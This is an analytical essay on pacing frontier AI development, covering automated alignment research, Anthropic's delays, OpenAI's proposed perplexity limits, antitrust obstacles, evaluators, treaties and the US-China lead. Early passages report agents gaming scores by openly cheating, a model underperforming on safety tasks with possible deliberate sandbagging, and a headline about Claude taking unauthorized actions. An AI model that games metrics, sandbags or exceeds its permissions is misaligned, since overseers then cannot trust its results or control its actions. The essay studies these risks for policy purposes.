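Fast agents can partly make up for poor judgement by doing more projects. Suppose people and agents choose between pairs of projects, where one project in each pair is useful and the other is useless. People who choose from 100 pairs with 77% accuracy get 77 useful projects. Agents that choose from 500 pairs with 60% accuracy get 300 useful projects and 200 useless ones. The agents do more useful research, but people have to separate it from the useless projects.

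Studying automated alignment runs takes longer than it might seem. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often came away with a wrong impression. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly. Other times they misunderstood the task's purpose and improved a score that no longer meant much.

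*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that automated alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety cases, even if no agent tries to sabotage it. This might happen, for example, if agents built from the same model make the same mistakes. If ten agents all trust a faulty test, their ten reports will agree, and a reader may mistake them for ten independent pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If a model did this deliberately, people would have even more to check.

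Automation therefore makes experiments easier to run, so human judgement becomes scarcer by comparison. More calendar time would help with judgement, because people could repeat the important experiments, look for shared errors and decide which results to trust.

### Using strong models during a delay

Access to strong models can change how much research fits into a delay. Suppose agents can do half of alignment research ten times as fast as people, but the other half still needs people working at their usual speed. Research overall would then go about 1.8 times as fast, so a six-month delay would give researchers nearly 11 months of work at the old pace. If agents could do 90% of the work, the same delay would give them almost 32 months. If the delay also removed access to the models, researchers would get only six months of work.

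The objection is that the same models can do capability research, and may be better at it. Developers can score a coding test or a training method automatically, but many alignment questions have no agreed measure. If agents could do 90% of capability research but only half of alignment research, six months of equal access would produce 32 months' worth of capability research and 11 months' worth of alignment research. If the pause stopped only large training runs, capability methods developed during it would add to the overhang.

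Lermen (2026) reports that Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Lermen also reports that in May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance of AI research without any human involvement by the end of 2028.

One approach is to allow strong models for safety work but forbid them for capability work. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei on Anthropic's plan to keep each new frontier model off capability research for 14 days. That plan relies on separating the two kinds of work, as does the AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve compute for safety research.

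But some work belongs to both categories. When OpenAI taught its model to remember instructions during long tasks, it made the model safer and almost certainly more useful to customers. An inspector who found agents working on that problem during a pause would have trouble deciding whether to stop them.

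## Can the leading developers slow down without handing over the lead?

A single company can slow down by a few weeks without losing much, but its rivals will then reach the next level of capability almost as soon as it would have. The leading American companies could together slow down by several months without losing their lead. They would probably need a law to do this, because competition law makes it risky for them to agree on limits themselves. In the autumn of 2026, the president and the Speaker of the House both opposed a slowdown. A slowdown longer than the American lead would require an agreement with China. Inspectors could check limits on chips much better than limits on ideas.

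### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pretraining its next generation of models in January instead of November. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. No security incident caused the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI's pauses earlier in the year, by contrast, followed accidents.

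Anthropic also carried out an earlier partial pause. In late summer, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before it could return to its old job.

Nobody can yet observe how the new delay affects the frontier, since a model that starts training in January won't be ready for months, but the size of the lead gives a rough idea. If Anthropic's closest rival is four weeks behind and doesn't depend on copying Anthropic, a six-week delay postpones the frontier by four weeks and puts Anthropic in second place for two weeks. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

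Even those few weeks may not last. If methods keep becoming six times as efficient each year, they improve by about 23% in six weeks, so the January run should produce a better model than the November run would have. The staff transfers in the same announcement got less notice but may therefore matter more, because people moved off capability research can't develop new training methods. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability research to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capability researchers. It hasn't disclosed how many capability researchers remain, so outsiders can't calculate the effect.

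Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. It can still use an unreleased model itself, so the pause doesn't delay the frontier. But followers can't distil a model that hasn't been released, so the pause may slow them more than it slows Anthropic.

Anthropic's rivals don't seem to have slowed down in response. The day before the announcement, the head of Google DeepMind attributed much of Gemini's recent improvement to AI models helping to build their successors. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published one that asked for shared limits but announced no new delay of its own. Anthropic therefore seems to have given up part of its lead to do some security and alignment work, hoping others will follow.

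A leading developer might be able to slow down without losing its lead if its rivals copied it, and Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) suggests that competition for recruits could lead them to. Amodei recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Recruits may well reward a company for publishing its safety tests, but a delay is harder to spread this way because a rival that doesn't copy it gets ahead.

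### What a 14-day wait costs

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately. He called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

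The wait doesn't stop research, since researchers can keep using the previous model. They lose only the extra speed that the new one would have given them. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days costs w × (1 − 1/r) days of progress:

| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
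| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times as fast | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

If each new model helps only a little more than the last, even the 90-day wait hardly slows anyone down. It slows developers substantially when one model greatly speeds up work on the next, which is the situation Amodei fears most. Legislators can adopt a rule like this without predicting when that will happen. For now, it mainly gives safety teams two weeks with a new model before developers use it to work on the next one.

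The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks measures on this scale are far too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he accepts that careful engineering solves most problems with today's systems, but rejects the assumption that it will be enough for much more capable ones. Anthropic's example encourages other companies to adopt its safety practices and also to race towards superintelligence. If those practices are still "woefully inadequate", as he believes, spreading them doesn't justify encouraging the race. He is right that the measures are small. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay together held Anthropic back by less than two months, whereas Amodei himself hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical capability.

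### From one company to all of them

Anthropic has said that one developer halting alone would achieve little, "primarily shifting leadership", according to the blog Live in the Future. In June 2026, two of its senior staff, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow frontier development (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

More than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with the training pauses that followed, but the companies' accidents explain the pauses at least as well, since the pauses came straight after them. The letter may have made it easier for managers to pause, because they knew many of their own researchers would approve.

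By September, Altman was telling OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, potentially alongside other laboratories (The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026)). Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected a shift towards safety to have downsides but thought it worthwhile.

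Amodei's September essay proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that the steps needn't happen strictly in that order.

His November essay turned the second step into an outline for an American law. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and Parekh lists five principles:

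| Principle | What companies would have to do | Does it slow them down? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Slightly |
| Testing and auditing | Submit to tests by government or licensed outsiders, who could block training as well as release | Only when a model fails |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders the access that employees have | Hardly |
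| Speed limit | Wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one | More as AI does more of the research |
| Pacing | Stop at capability thresholds until safety and security catch up | Possibly for a long time |

The last principle could produce a far longer delay than the other four. It is also the least finished, because nobody has agreed on the thresholds or on what evidence would let a company pass one. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

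He wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the law. Mowshowitz agrees on both. Liability gives a company a reason to delay a risky release that the law would have allowed, though neither provision sets a pace for development.

### Why the companies can't simply agree

American competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised one another not to train models above a certain level before 2028, a court could treat the promise as a cartel, and customers who won a lawsuit over it could claim three times their losses. A safety motive might not protect the companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers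 argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a justification for the ban.

Companies have several legally safer options. They can agree on how to test a model, because courts weigh the benefits of a technical standard against any harm to competition. Each can decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did. They can also lobby together for a law that slows them all, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. The Justice Department can tell companies it has no plans to sue over a particular agreement, but that doesn't stop a state or a customer from suing. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

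Critics of the big companies think these obstacles are justified. Live in the Future points out that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion in December 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026, and that a coordinated pause would freeze competition just when Anthropic was ahead. The journalist Huang Tianyuan adds that only a few very large companies could afford the outside evaluation and constant monitoring that the companies now propose, so the industry might become an oligopoly under strict government control (黄 (2026), in *阿尔特曼、马斯克，同时给AI踩刹车*).

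This objection applies to some of the measures more than others. A fixed capability threshold would help challengers, because the leaders would have to wait there while everyone else caught up. Expensive audits would hurt challengers, and exempting smaller companies would protect a start-up only until it grew large enough to threaten the leaders. A pause would also cost the leader money. The same blog estimates that six months without progress would cost the frontier companies a total of over $60 billion in annual revenue, and the fastest-growing company would presumably lose the most.

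### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI agrees that the companies need shared limits, but it has proposed a different way to set them. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The essay doesn't specify where the first threshold should be, who would check the safeguards, or what would happen to a company that ignored the threshold.

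OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to stop at an agreed capability limit until they have, for example, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which indicates how badly a pretrained model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower scores are better. The company tracks the logarithm of perplexity on its own unpublished code. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), that figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70.

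Companies can't yet compare their models' errors per token, because their models divide text into tokens, the fragments they read, in different ways. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units, but one divides it into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600. Their errors per token are 0.80 and 0.63. If the rule barred errors per token below 0.70, the second company would be breaking it and the first could continue training, although their models are equally good.

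Dividing the error by the number of letters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. The companies would also need to test their models on the same text, but each now uses its own private code. An outside evaluator could test every company's model on a text kept secret so that no company could train on it. Even then, the score would not reflect any capability that models gain in later training.

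Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company that learns it is only slightly behind may speed up. Any system that lets rivals check one another's pace will have this risk unless an outsider keeps the figures confidential.

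### How an evaluator would check

Embedded evaluators matter to all these proposals because outsiders can't see what a company does with an unreleased model. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators, and METR has run pilot assessments at four companies, according to Huang.

To check compliance with the 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator would first use the computing cluster's records to establish when training ended. The evaluator would then check the company's access logs to see which employees and automated programs had used the new model since then. The evaluator could also read a random sample of those sessions to see whether they concerned safety or capability, and talk to staff in private. A company that wanted to cheat would have to falsify several sets of records and keep many employees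 quiet.

Some evasions would be harder to catch. A company could keep making small changes to a finished model and claim that training hadn't ended, or use a nearly finished version instead. Work that makes a model both safer and more capable would lead to honest disagreements. An evaluator can probably report reliably on what people did, but much less reliably on why.

Evaluators also have less power than bank supervisors, who can demand documents by law and order a bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic invited its evaluators and could presumably ask them to leave. Even with such legal powers, Federal Reserve examiners worked inside JPMorgan for years without closely inspecting the office that lost over $6 billion on derivatives in 2012. Amodei's second principle would give testers the legal power to block training, which would make their findings much harder to ignore.

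### Washington's answer

President Trump rejected a slowdown the day after Amodei's September essay. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, and he blamed "negative forces" for the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, and said companies should take the lead in making AI safer (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought a divided Congress was unlikely to pass important safety legislation before a major incident.

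On 29 September, Trump nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure that they don't hack other systems.
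2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
4. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. Amodei described it as only a start, while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

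The accord doesn't limit the pace of development, so it doesn't delay frontier development. It could still make a later limit easier to enforce. If outside evaluators already work inside all the companies, a law that sets a threshold can rely on them from its first day. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but a president's signature doesn't exempt them from competition law if they discuss limiting output.

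The politics may change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress (Parekh). Trump could veto a pacing law, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The companies also disagree. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman described to his employees three proposals the industry has discussed, and it predicts that OpenAI will find it very hard to get every frontier developer to accept one of them.

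### Beijing and other governments

Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. It had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei's plan asks China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its best chips from Chinese companies. Altman places more emphasis on rules the two countries would write together, according to Huang, whereas Amodei wants to widen the American lead first.

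The United States and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced during Xi Jinping's state visit in September. The hotline doesn't slow either country's AI development, but it could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Trump seems to have little interest in cooperating further. In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

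Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate what Prime Minister Andy Burnham calls a Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 is a sensible place to start because the United States and China both belong to it. Nothing Burnham has announced would limit how fast anyone develops AI, though common rules on disclosure would help governments check compliance with such a limit later.

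Some researchers have gone much further and published the full text of a treaty. One draft would stop countries from developing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a hundredth of what a large recent model may use, and would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Its drafters admit that the world would lose useful AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets, but they consider racing more dangerous.

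### What inspectors could see

The draft's limit on unregistered clusters helps enforce its limit on training runs. Sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so someone who hid one unregistered cluster of that size would need about five years to reach the amount of computation at which training runs are banned. Larger clusters would be illegal unless registered, and they are harder to hide.

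| Activity | What an inspector could check | Chance of noticing a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips | The output of a handful of factories | High |
| Building a large data centre | Satellite pictures, power lines and cooling equipment | High |
| Running a very large training run | Records from registered sites, with inspectors on the spot | Fairly high with access, low without it |
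| Reinforcement learning | The same records, but the work looks much like serving customers | Low to moderate |
| Small experiments | Almost nothing, since a few chips are enough | Very low |
| Inventing a better method | Publications, and what researchers are willing to tell | Very low |

Even the first two rows have limits. Estimates of the number of smuggled chips in China range from thousands to about a million, so a treaty would have to begin with a count of existing chips, and each side would doubt that count. Satellite pictures show how much electricity a site can use, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Finding that out requires on-site inspectors or tamper-resistant equipment in the chips, and both governments would worry about spying.

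The last row describes the most serious problem, because better methods gradually weaken a limit on computing. If methods became six times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 operations would match today's runs of 10^26 after about two and a half years. If the compute needed for a given result halved every eight months, matching them would take almost four and a half years. Progress would probably be slower under a treaty, but a limit that covers only chips would still weaken over time, so governments would have to keep lowering it. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient methods, though inspectors would find this part the hardest to enforce.

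### How much cheating could a country accept?

On the figures in Carlsmith's analysis of restraint, an agreement with China can be safer than a race even if the United States can't be sure that China will obey it, though people often say such an agreement would be worthless. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country rushes, 60% if its rival wins and 10% if neither rushes. If q is the probability that the rival secretly breaks the agreement and wins, a country that keeps its word faces a risk of 10 + 50q per cent, which is lower than 50% as long as q is below 80%.

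Governments care about more than extinction. Suppose American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as an additional 30 percentage points of extinction risk. They should then keep the agreement only if the chance of Chinese cheating is below 50%. If they feel the same about China but think all the extinction risks are a tenth as large, the limit falls to about 11%.

Disagreements about verification are therefore partly disagreements about how dangerous AI is. Someone who fears losing control of AI can accept inspections that would miss many violations, while someone who mainly fears China needs inspections that miss almost none. Better verification and better evidence of the danger both make an agreement attractive to more people. Trump says the warnings are exaggerated, so he would probably need much stricter inspections than Carlsmith's example implies.

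### Spending the lead

Without an agreement with China, American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows. Critics have a good case that slowing down would help China. American courts would enforce a law limiting the pace of development, and American newspapers would report violations, while Chinese companies would face no limit. Estimates of the lead differ by several months, so a government could use it all up by mistake. The lead could also disappear at once if spies stole a leading model's weights.

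Amodei's answer is to protect the lead with export controls while spending part of it on caution. He supports three bills in Congress for this purpose, Mowshowitz reports, including the Chip Security Act, which would help the government to find out where exported chips end up. Suppose the United States always wants to stay three months ahead. A lead of seven months then leaves four to spend. Strict enforcement of the chip rules might lengthen the lead to about 11 months, which leaves eight. If half of any American delay passes on to Chinese developers, both allowances double:

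| Share of the delay that passes to followers | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 11 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half | 8 months | 16 months |

Eight months would be enough for several of the measures that Amodei proposes. If each model makes research one and a half times as fast, a 90-day wait per model would set progress back by a month each time, so four waits would use up four months. The other four months could be used for a stop at a capability threshold while researchers studied a particular failure. A country that started with the waits would also learn how much they slowed progress before committing to a longer stop.

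American companies might just as easily use the country's lead over China to race each other, because no single company controls that lead. Anthropic can't use eight months of it to slow down when OpenAI is only a few weeks behind. Only a rule that binds all the American companies would let them use the lead that way. Without one, each company will focus on beating its American rivals, and none will slow down because China is weaker.

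The US government has its own reasons not to use its lead to slow down. Trump wants the United States to stay ahead, and a president who sees the lead as a source of power will see every month of caution as a loss. Someone who doubts the estimates can also consider any lead too small. If officials insist on staying a full year ahead, neither the 7-month lead nor the 11-month lead leaves room to slow down.

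So far, Washington has adopted only half of Amodei's bargain. It tightened the chip rules in November 2026, but no federal law requires American developers to slow down. A law could link the two, for example by requiring American companies to stay within a capability threshold while the best Chinese model remained more than three months behind. The limit would lapse if a Chinese developer came closer, which would answer part of Johnson's objection. But this would depend on someone measuring the gap honestly, and a company that wanted to escape the limit would have an incentive to exaggerate how close Chinese developers were.
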